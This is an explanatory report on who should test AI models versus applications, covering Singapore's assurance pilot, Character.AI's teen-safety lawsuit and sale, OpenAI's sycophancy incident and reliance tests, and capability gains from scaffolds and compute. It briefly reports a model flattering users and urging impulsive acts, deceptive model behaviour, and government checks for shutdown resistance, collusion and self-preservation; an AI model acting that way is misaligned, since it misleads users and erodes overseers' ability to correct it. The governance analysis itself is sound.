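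Bloch, Guyot and Griffith (2025), in *Governance doesn't stand still*, explain that the centre had been consulting on how to extend the standard to developers, but most industry respondents asked for something simpler. A 2025 survey had also found that many organisations agreed with ethical standards for AI but had not put them into practice, and that smaller organisations struggled more with practices that need a lot of resources. Under the new guidance, a small firm can begin by screening its AI uses for unacceptable or unusual risks and assess each use in detail later.

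The National AI Centre's 2025 guidance covers both models and applications but doesn't always separate them. Its term "AI system" includes the model unless the difference matters. Some of its questions for spotting higher risk concern the technology, such as whether the system's workings are opaque to the people who build or use it. Others concern the use, such as whether an output has a legal effect on someone or whether the system deals with children. The centre acknowledges that one organisation may not know or control all these factors, and asks companies to share what they know.

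### Singapore tests finished products

Singapore has gone furthest in making applications the focus of testing. In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). About half the participants were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places.

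The applications came from ten industries, including healthcare, banking and technology. Among them were a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, an airport chatbot, a coding assistant and software for screening job candidates. Twelve of the applications were for staff and five were for outside users. Each application had to be live or intended for live use. The tester had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed it, and had to test more than the underlying model.

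Each pair first chose the risks that mattered most, then a way to measure them, a set of test inputs and a method for judging the outputs. Most of the deployers worried about inaccurate or incomplete answers. The next most common concerns were breaking rules specific to the use and producing unsafe content.

Testers used model benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with agreed ways to score the answers, for only five of the 17 applications. They simulated unusual situations for ten, wrote or collected test data specific to the use for nine, and tried to provoke failures with hostile inputs for seven. Some applications had more than one kind of test.

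Benchmarks worked for risks that many products share, such as toxic content or insecure code, but could not show whether a chatbot answered correctly from a company's own documents. Standard measures could also miss what mattered in a particular use. For example, a summary of a colonoscopy report may get most facts right but give the wrong number of polyps, and a score that weights every fact equally would fall only slightly.

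Applications also differed in what counted as unsafe. Fourtitude, which supplies customer service chatbots in Malaysia, needed to avoid offending local religious and racial sensitivities, so its tester wrote attacks for that setting. One measure at Changi Airport was how often the chatbot refused questions it should have answered. A more cautious model might do better on a general safety benchmark but worse on this measure.

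Testers may need to see inside an application, as Changi General Hospital's tool shows. The tool extracts facts from medical reports and recommends follow-up according to clinical guidelines. The tester, Softserve, compared the final output with an expert's answer. It also checked the extracted facts, then used the guidelines' decision tree to work out which recommendation those facts implied. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the hospital knows to repair the recommendation step.

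The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* also says that a model at the top of a public benchmark ranking may still fail once a company connects it to specialised data, adds filters or uses it for long conversations. Deployers still often rely on suppliers' benchmark scores and demonstrations, according to a May 2026 report by the Partnership on AI and Resaro, one of the pilot's testers. Tech Edition describes the report in *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance*.

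The pilot is good evidence of how companies test applications and the obstacles they face, but weaker evidence that such tests make products safer. The organisers chose not to see the results, so there is no count of faults that application tests caught and model tests missed. The testing firms also have a commercial interest in showing that application tests work.

### What a few hundred test cases can show

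Most testers in the pilot used a few hundred test cases. If an application fails in 1% of uses, a tester who tries 300 cases drawn at random from all its uses has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of seeing no failures. Seeing none is therefore fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. But if the application fails once in 10,000 uses, a tester would see no failures in the same test about 97% of the time.

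Catching a failure this rare with 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 random prompts. In a guest article in the pilot's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI estimates about 10,000, but that many would miss the failure about 37% of the time. The higher number strengthens his argument that testers should not rely on random prompts alone. He recommends simulating unusual users and situations, where failures are more likely.

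Simulation helps only if someone thinks of the right situation. Pooled incident reports can catch some of the faults that nobody thought to simulate.

### A starter kit, a standard and agents

IMDA has turned some of these lessons into voluntary guidance, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind ChatGPT.) The consultation draft covered invented content, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next*. The later version covers five risks and explains how to test for them before an application goes live, how to decide what score is good enough, and how much testing different settings require.

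Singapore has also proposed an international standard for testing generative AI systems with benchmarks and hostile inputs. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia expects the standard to make test results easier to reproduce and compare. If it does, deployers could trust their suppliers' tests more.

The starter kit does not yet cover AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with some independence, and only three of the pilot's applications used a model to direct an agent's steps. Singapore issued a separate framework for agents in 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Ensuring Safe AI*, Josephine Teo, the responsible minister, has warned that agents bring new risks, including malfunction and weaker human oversight.

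The AI Verify Foundation considers it necessary to test the intermediate steps an agent takes. An agent may produce a correct final answer after opening a file it had no permission to read. In the pilot, the testing firm Advai designed better attacks on a scam-checking tool by using what it knew about how the tool's parts passed work to one another.

### How twenty jurisdictions divide the duties

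Schwab and colleagues studied 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the United Kingdom, so their findings can help show whether Canada, Australia and Singapore are typical. Five researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills that address general-purpose AI, up to 30 July 2026. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

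The researchers looked for provisions on four subjects: assessing systemic risk, evaluating AI, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Two of the subjects allow a direct comparison between the layers.

| Kind of provision | Attached to deployment or use | Attached to the provider or the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 43 fall on deployers | 40 fall on providers |
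| Prohibition | 90 concern a use | 24 concern a capability |

Another 13 prohibitions concern a harmful outcome, whatever produced it. The prohibitions clearly focus on uses, but the evaluation duties are almost evenly split. By contrast, only three provisions on systemic risk assign the assessment to deployers, while most assign it to public authorities or providers. This makes sense because a single deployer can seldom see a risk that spreads across many products.

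Only the EU and South Korea make any duty depend on a property of the model itself. Korea's threshold is 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test. Yet half of the 52 definitions in the study describe a model, and only four describe a system in the EU's sense. Governments often define the model and then write rules for its use, which can leave a company unsure which layer a rule covers.

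India's AI Governance Guidelines of 2025 mostly concern how a system operates. They call for human approval before an AI system takes critical actions on its own, and for tests of whether people can stop or override it. They also propose a national incident database that organisations can report to without fear of a penalty. Schwab and colleagues group India with Singapore as governments that publish evaluation methods but do not require anyone to use them.

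These counts treat a strict duty the same as a weak suggestion. Only six of the 136 evaluation provisions are in binding law, and 90 allow organisations to assess themselves, so the Singapore pilot is unusual in requiring outside testers. The study leaves out companies' own commitments, which mostly cover models, and general laws on matters such as hiring or medicine, which mostly cover uses. A provider may also supply a finished system without having trained the model. The near tie on evaluation is therefore a rough guide to how often governments choose each unit.

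### What deployers know and what they can afford

The best reason to give duties to deployers is that they know what a failure would mean. Changi General Hospital could say which facts in a report matter, and Fourtitude knew what would offend its clients' customers. The argument for regulating only uses is based on much the same knowledge.

Deployers who know how an AI system is used may still lack access to the model. In its guide for managers, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada acknowledges that managers cannot address every problem that comes from the model. New South Wales nevertheless asks its government agencies to assess whether an AI system resists shutdown or shows signs of deception, collusion or self-preservation. An agency that sees only its own tasks would struggle to judge this. OpenAI found the deceptive behaviour of GPT-6.1 Astra with tests that few agencies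 could match.

Testers in Singapore had trouble getting the access they needed, even with willing participants. Suitable test data was hard to find or produce for 13 of the 17 applications. Privacy, confidentiality and security limits hampered testing of five, sometimes by denying testers access to the data, the model's instructions or the application itself. For four, testers could not trace enough of what happened between input and output. A small customer outside a government pilot could expect less cooperation.

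Testing also took many of the pilot's pairs 50 to 100 hours in total, and it took a few of them hundreds. If each of the 18,000 organisations that used Azure OpenAI in late 2023 spent 75 hours testing one application, the total would be 1.35 million hours. A significant change to the model could require repeating much of that work.

Each deployer would need to do some of this testing itself. A hospital, for example, cannot reuse an airport's test of whether a chatbot gives correct directions. But thousands of customers would gain little by each testing the same model for toxic content or common attacks. The pilot's use of benchmarks suggests a sensible division in which developers test for risks that many applications share, and deployers test accuracy, compliance with local rules and how well people check the output.

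Deployers would still need to run a smaller set of shared tests, because their own instructions and tools can weaken a model's safeguards. The division also depends on developers doing their share, and a duty on one company may lead another to do less. Laufer and colleagues examine this possibility with game theory.

### What the developer has to pass on

A deployer can rely on a developer's tests only if it knows what they covered. Guardrail 8 of the 2024 standard from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists in detail what developers should disclose, including limitations, relevant test results, safeguards and the origin of the data. The Canadian guide adds test methods and control over versions, and the Singapore pilot shows the value of tracing an application's steps.

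| Information | What the deployer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Known limits and faults | Reject unsuitable uses and test the weak points first |
| Results and methods of tests on similar tasks | Judge whether the results apply, and avoid repeating sound tests |
| Existing safeguards and the risks they address | Add what is missing without disabling what is there |
| Origin of the training data and any known bias | Choose which groups of people to check most closely |
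| Model version, with notice of changes | Decide when to test again |
| Records of the steps between input and output | Find out which part caused a fault |

Some of this information has to come from the company that built the application. At San Diego, OpenAI could describe GPT-4, but only Epic could explain which notes its tool read and how it divided the 8,192 tokens. A hospital with that information could warn doctors when a long record might produce an incomplete summary. Epic would also have to pass on what it learned from OpenAI, because the hospital would not otherwise receive it.

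Guardrail 8 asks deployers, in turn, to tell suppliers how they expect to use a system and to report faults, incidents and unexpected bias. When privacy rules prevent a deployer from sending real records, it can send artificial ones that reproduce the problem. For example, a hospital could write a fictional patient history that leads the tool to make the same mistake. The deployer and supplier should also agree in advance on who investigates problems and who decides when to switch the system off.

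The Australian standard lets developers withhold commercially sensitive information, which could easily include the test results a deployer most needs. One solution would be to give an independent tester confidential access. Publication matters more for small deployers. Canada's code asks developers of public systems to publish the systems' abilities and limits, so a company like NewCo could read them without negotiating. Developers could publish test methods and notices of model changes in the same way.

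## Companion chatbots and harms that arise in the product

A companion chatbot is an application built for ongoing personal conversation, in which the AI usually plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI, one of the best known, in 2021 and opened it to the public in September 2022. Until 2024 the company was both developer and deployer. It trained its own model and ran the app, so it could test or change either without a supplier's help.

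### What one lawsuit alleged

Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after he turned 14. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Garcia, 2024) alleges that he became dependent on the app, that characters held sexual conversations with him although he had mentioned his age, and that one character repeatedly brought up suicide after he had spoken of it. A therapist who saw him five times in late 2023 did not know he was using the app.

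Much of the complaint concerns how the product worked. A user could create a character by writing a name, a description, a greeting and some sample dialogue, but the model wrote everything the character said after the greeting. The creator could not read other people's conversations with the character. Garcia alleges that characters behaved sexually even when their creators had told them not to. If so, creators' instructions controlled the model only weakly.

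She also objects to features that made the software resemble a person, including typing dots, hesitations such as "uhm", realistic voices, and characters that insisted they were human. The company advertised AI that could "hear you, understand you, and remember you". Garcia (2025) told the US Senate that memory, flattery and the encouragement of long conversations were deliberate choices to hook children.

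The other main issue was minors' access to the app. Character.AI set a minimum age of 13, or 16 in the European Union, but did not verify users' ages, according to ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot*. Garcia alleges that Apple's app store rated the app as suitable for ages 12 and up until about July 2024, when the minimum rose to 17. Children then complained in reviews that they had lost access. If this is accurate, the new rating kept some minors out without any change to the model.

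In May 2025 a federal judge dismissed one claim and let the rest proceed. She held that the app is a product under liability law when the alleged defect is in its design rather than in the ideas or expressions within it, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. At that stage a court asks only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so the ruling did not find that the app caused the death. But it made the app's design a possible basis for liability. Missing age checks can be called a design defect more easily than any single sentence the model produced.

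### What the company changed, and when

Character.AI announced its first restrictions on sexual conversations with minors on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. Later measures, described in TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*, added a link to a suicide prevention line when a conversation touched on self-harm and a reminder to all users after an hour of chatting. The company also planned to show parents how long their children spent on the service and which characters they talked to most.

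On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day at first and lower the limit as the date approached, Fortune (2025) reported. To estimate ages, the company combined its own model with outside tools such as Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*.

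The company said it was responding partly to questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". A filter can block a sexual or violent message, but it has nothing to block when a lonely 14-year-old exchanges hundreds of harmless messages a day with a character. The company's remedy was to remove the feature from the product for teenagers. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the affected group at about 10% of 20 million users, or 2 million people.

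The age limit also came three years after the service opened. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about whether the age checks would work and about wider harms from chatbots. Even a perfect age check would not help an adult who had come to depend on a character.

### A sale tests the promises

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which bid more than $32 million, as the winning bidder for the app, the brand and the AI models. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of the bid was in cash and that the deal covered 21 million accounts. Disney agreed to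 pay $20 million for other assets, including a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Both sales needed court approval, and the company expected to complete them around 31 December.

Voluntary safeguards are vulnerable when a company is sold. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract included none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set on the treatment of user data. Character.ai said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the terms exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. On safety more generally, it said only that the buyer was committed to maintaining its standards. The buyer will acquire the age checks along with the app, but could later weaken them unless a law or the sale order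 prevents it.

### Below every catastrophic threshold

The frontier companies' safety frameworks would not have singled out this product. They cover dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Character.AI sold fluent conversation in character, which models well behind the frontier can provide. Garcia's complaint cites press reports that the company stopped building its own models in 2024 and instead further trained openly available ones such as Meta's Llama. A capability test of such a model would not cover what made the product risky: the user's age, the hours spent talking, and a character designed to seem real.

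Lowering the threshold would not help, because almost any capable language model can play an affectionate character. A threshold low enough to cover Character.AI would also cover homework tutors and note summarisers. The nearest category in the existing frameworks is harmful manipulation, but the EU code's version concerns large populations or important decision-makers. One teenager's attachment to a character does not fit that description well, and it is debatable whether millions of separate attachments would.

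OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) shows that the company handles the two kinds of risk separately. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests.) Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treated the GPT-5.1 models as High risk in biology and chemistry, and saw no plausible chance that they would reach that level in cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Elsewhere in the document, among its baseline safety tests, it reported how the models handled emotionally dependent users. Those tests were only a few weeks old.

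### How a faulty update became a release test

After an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, OpenAI began to consider such behaviour when deciding whether to release a model. The update, which finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, made the model *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive acts.

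OpenAI traced the fault to training. It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the effect worse.

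OpenAI had several chances to catch the sycophancy before release. The update did well in automated tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, as one would expect of a model trained to please them. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and the frontier checks covered dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI overrode its testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

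It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, block a launch even without a precise measure of them. Its account gives no sycophancy scores, so outsiders cannot tell from it how much more sycophantic the update had made the model, or how large an increase would now stop a release.

Emotional reliance is better documented. In August 2025 a California couple sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to take his life, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, describes work with more than 170 clinicians on suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and emotional reliance. Emotional reliance includes exclusive attachment to the model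 at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened attachment. Only 0.03% of messages showed such signs, so a few hundred messages drawn at random would probably include none. OpenAI therefore also built tests from difficult conversations, including ones that earlier models had handled badly, and used other AI models to grade the answers.

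The scores below are the proportion of answers that did not break OpenAI's policies. They describe hard cases, not ordinary use.

| Test and models compared | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance: GPT-5 Instant, August and October 2025 | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health: GPT-5 Instant, August and October 2025 | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance: GPT-5 Instant (October) and GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.986 | 0.945 |
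| Mental health: GPT-5 Instant (October) and GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.944 | 0.883 |
| Emotional reliance, users under 18: GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna | 0.927 | 0.734 |

The first two rows come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On the emotional reliance test, the failure rate fell from 49.3% to 2.4%, a reduction of about 95%. OpenAI estimated a smaller reduction, about 80%, in unsatisfactory answers of this kind in real use. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesired answers, though they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI used the same definitions of good and bad answers to train the model and to track its progress, so the emotional reliance score probably overstates the improvement.

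OpenAI then added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. Tests for harms that people had noticed in products thus became part of the review of every new model, including models used in products whose makers would not have thought to test for them.

However, a poor test result does not necessarily stop a release. GPT-5.1 Instant failed the emotional reliance test 5.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for its predecessor. OpenAI called this a slight regression, promised to investigate and released the model. Its report does not specify a score that would have prevented the release. OpenAI said GPT-5.2 did better.

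A larger drop in test performance followed in October 2026, when OpenAI began moving ChatGPT's free users to GPT-6 Luna. The failure rate on a test of emotional reliance among users under 18 rose from 7.3% to 26.6%, according to Wallstreetcn's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026). Publishing the score lets outsiders see the decline, but without a stated minimum score, OpenAI could release the model and still be following its own procedure.

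### Age checks, sessions and the model's manner

Safeguards that depend on who the user is have to start in the application. The company that runs the accounts can ask for proof of age, offer parental controls and limit session length. A model usually has only the text it receives, and a 14-year-old can claim to be 20. The application also determines whether the product remembers past conversations, sends notifications or shows a character typing.

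How the software answers depends mainly on the model. Flattery, claims to be human and encouragement to withdraw from friends can appear in any conversation, and an application builder cannot write instructions for every conversation. In its April repair, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, on the Sunday after the release. This quickly reduced much of the harm, but OpenAI still had to restore the earlier model, which took about 24 hours starting on Monday.

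Some protections depend on both the model and the application. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model trained not to engage in romantic role-play with users under 18 or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. The model behaves this way when the user is "known or predicted to be under 18", so it needs information from the system around it. OpenAI also gives the model safety signals gathered across conversations, because no single message may reveal that someone is in danger. OpenAI runs its main tests of difficult prompts without these outer safeguards, so the results also give some evidence of how the model would behave in other companies' products.

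The finished product still needs its own test. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that had tighter content limits and let parents block access during certain hours. In October, the child safety group Common Sense Media called it an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

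### One company or two

A company that controls both the model and the application can act quickly. OpenAI noticed the sycophancy in real use, changed the instructions and replaced the model within days, then used difficult conversations from its product to test later models. Character.AI had similar control until 2024, yet most of its known changes for minors came after Garcia sued. A company with this control may still not act quickly, because it profits from long conversations and a teenager has none of the bargaining power that a hospital has with a software supplier.

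Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the teenage version of ChatGPT proves OpenAI can switch off harmful features and chooses to leave them on for adults. That goes too far, since adults can reasonably want fiction or frankness that would be wrong for a child of 13. But adults can also become dependent on a chatbot, and OpenAI itself says that its models should not encourage dependence at any age.

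When one company develops the model and another builds the application, the division of responsibility depends on how the builder gets the model. If the builder downloads the weights, as Character.AI reportedly did with Llama, it can retrain the model to be warmer or more flattering. If it does, the developer's score for emotional reliance may no longer apply, and the builder should repeat the test because it was the last to change how the model responds.

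If the developer hosts the model, a chatbot's builder may know that a user is 14 but be unable to retrain the model. The developer can retrain it but may not know the user's age or how long the user has been talking. The builder therefore has to pass on the age, and the developer has to provide a way to receive it and train the model to take it into account. The builder can set session limits without the developer's help.

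## Systems that become more capable than their base model

A company that builds a companion chatbot can make a model more harmful without making it more capable. Other builders make the model more capable by connecting it to tools, letting it retry after a failure, or paying for more computation on each task. An increase in capability that does not come from a better base model is called a *non-model gain*. A developer that tests only the base model before release may measure much less capability than its customers later obtain.

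### From Naptime to Big Sleep

Google's Big Sleep system looks for security flaws in software. It grew out of Naptime, a project by Google's security research team, Project Zero. In 2024 Meta published a benchmark that gave a language model the source code of a small program and asked for an input that would break it. The model had to answer at once, without showing any reasoning or running the program. Models did poorly, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

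Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically hard, because human researchers form a guess, test it and try again. They gave models a tool for browsing the code, a debugger for watching the program run and a Python interpreter for calculations. The system automatically checked whether each attempt had worked. The scores below are for buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. A score of 1.00 means the model solved every task.

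| Model | No tools, 1 try | No tools, 20 tries | Tools, 1 try | Tools, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

With one try and no tools, GPT-4 Turbo scored almost the same as GPT-3.5 Turbo. With tools, the difference between them was large. Gemini 1.5 Flash's best score rose from 0.26 to 0.72 when the researchers added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability. Gains were smaller on a second set of tests, which covered more advanced memory errors. After the researchers removed an unintended shortcut from those tests, tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score over 20 tries from 0.32 to 0.55.

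Repeated attempts help because one success is enough. If a model solves a task in 5% of independent attempts, it has about a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts and a 99% chance in 100. But the user has to recognise the success. A crash clearly shows that a program has failed, whereas someone who asks for 20 medical opinions still has to work out which one is right.

Naptime became Big Sleep when Google DeepMind joined the project. In October 2024, when the system was running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the team gave it a set of recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database engine, and asked it to look for related flaws. It found an exploitable memory error, which SQLite's developers fixed the same day, before it appeared in an official release. Project Zero (2024) then tried to find the error by *fuzzing*, feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, but had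 not found it after 150 hours of processor time. The team still thought that a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

In July 2025, Google Cloud announced that Google had used Big Sleep and intelligence about attackers to find an SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about and were about to use. The following month, Google reported the first 20 flaws Big Sleep had found in open-source software (Çelebi, 2025, *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection*).

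Big Sleep now checks new code in Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, every day. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares it with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer designed for JavaScript engines. From April to September 2026, Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37. Groß calls this roughly a tie and recommends using both, since each found flaws the other missed. This is still a clear advance on 2024, when the team's assessment of Big Sleep was modest.

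The Chrome team built another system around Gemini to search the rest of the browser's code. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a knowledge base of past flaws, a second agent that criticises the first one's findings, and repeated runs to allow for variation in the answers. Two recent versions of Chrome together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. It is unclear how much the system contributed, because the base models also improved after 2024 and outside researchers were sending in far more reports.

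### Three sources of added capability

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a June paper from Google DeepMind and GovAI, divide non-model gains into three main kinds.

*Inference gain* comes from using more computation when a trained model runs, for example by having it reason for longer or by combining several of its answers. One such method let a small open model, Qwen3-4B, perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

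*Systems gain* comes from what builders add after the usual training, such as tools, elaborate instructions or a *scaffold* (software that organises a model's work into steps). Big Sleep is the paper's main example, and GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 0.02 to 0.71 in Naptime suggests how large the gain can be. Systems gain also includes improvement from further training for a narrow use. In Google's tests on V8, a version of Gemini 3.5 Flash specialised for cybersecurity found 55 confirmed flaws, compared with 47 for the general version, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (2026).

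Fine-tuning changes the model itself, but Goemans and colleagues count the resulting improvement as a non-model gain because it does not come from the original developer's standard training. A framework that uses the term therefore has to specify who repeats the tests after fine-tuning.

*Asset gain* comes from combining a model with something restricted that its developer and testers did not have, such as classified data or specialised hardware. A government might, for example, give a model its own list of undisclosed software flaws. Outsiders can hardly measure the effect. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training computation, but one cannot infer from that figure how much a particular secret asset would add.

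According to the paper, other gains are likely to matter later. A model could control a robot, or keep learning after release and drift from the behaviour its developer tested. Large numbers of interacting agents could also produce effects that would not show up in tests of a single agent.

### How much computation and scaffolding added in 2026

The best measurements of inference gain come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) gave six models far more tokens than most published tests allow. It used the same simple scaffold throughout and averaged the gains across the models.

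| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

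The mathematics result comes from only 12 tasks, and the gain varied widely between models. There was less to gain on the two software benchmarks, partly because testers already allow large budgets for them. On HealthBench, by contrast, performance levelled off within a small budget.

Letting models submit more than one answer added between 6 and 17 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct and 9 when they did not. Even the lower figure may overstate the gain for an ordinary user, because the models received credit if any of their answers was right, while a user would have to choose one.

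The effect in cybersecurity was much larger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon of the most advanced models from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more than older ones, so a developer that tests each new model with the same token limit could underestimate each one by more than the last.

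Evidence on scaffolds is less consistent. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on ten vulnerability-finding tasks. The model solved all ten for $8.58 with a scaffold called OpenCode, but only five for $49.34 with another called Cybench. The study suggests that the weaker scaffold may have discarded useful information, though it did not isolate the cause.

A better scaffold may also make a model do more work. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and found that those with higher average scores also had higher average costs. Some of the apparent gain from the scaffold may therefore come from additional inference. Success may also raise costs, because an agent that reaches more levels plays for longer.

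In ordinary software engineering, the scaffold can make little difference to success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the scaffold affected cost more than accuracy. The ranked systems solved between 87% and 99% of the tasks, which leaves little room for improvement. AISI finds that additional computation helps most where a model can check its own work and recover from mistakes, as it can with code, mathematics and cyberattacks. The ability to carry out cyberattacks is one of the main things that frontier frameworks are designed to measure.

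### Three ways a model-level framework can fail

The first failure Goemans and colleagues describe is an *elicitation failure*, in which the developer misses an ability that somebody else later brings out. Meta's benchmark failed in this way with GPT-4 Turbo. Even a developer that tests with tools cannot try every scaffold customers might invent.

In a *mitigation failure*, the developer finds a dangerous ability but cannot make it safe. Cybersecurity is especially difficult because finding flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. If the developer removes this ability, the people who fix software such as Chrome lose it too. The developer therefore has to decide who may use it, and attackers can pretend to be defenders.

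The third problem is *overhang cost*, the expected harm from missing an ability. It can rise even if the developer's tests are as good as before. Building a scaffold costs little compared with training a model, and anyone can copy a published design, so more people can use the ability that the tests missed. The paper cites a complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in autumn 2025. By November 2026 attackers were using teams of AI agents to speed up intrusions, according to *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026).

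Goemans and colleagues focus on elicitation failure. They make a good argument that it will become more common, but they do not estimate how often it has already caused developers to miss a dangerous ability. AISI's measurements support the argument better than the paper's own examples do, because AISI held the model fixed and changed only the budget.

### Better tests, monitoring and forecasts

Developers could use their tests to estimate what a person with a given amount of money, skill and time could get from a model, since nobody can establish the most that the model could ever do. AISI's practice of reporting results at several token budgets suits this approach. Such testing costs more, and developers may still not anticipate what a determined customer would build.

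Outside partners can supply expertise or assets that the developer lacks. For instance, a national security agency could help test a model with restricted data. But the findings may apply only to that agency's data, and the developer may be unable to share them with its customers.

After release, developers could watch leaderboards, code repositories and social media for new techniques, then test their models again. This should catch popular scaffolds, but attackers have no reason to publish theirs. Forecasting could help fill the gap. It looks most promising for inference gain, where performance often rises fairly smoothly with computation. Systems gain is harder to predict, and asset gain may not even have a reliable starting point for a forecast.

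### Systems, companies, agents and cloud services

The paper's other proposals would give some of the work to organisations or services beyond the model itself.

| What the duties attach to | What they might require | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Builders of unusually capable systems test them and add safeguards | Finding those builders among thousands of others |
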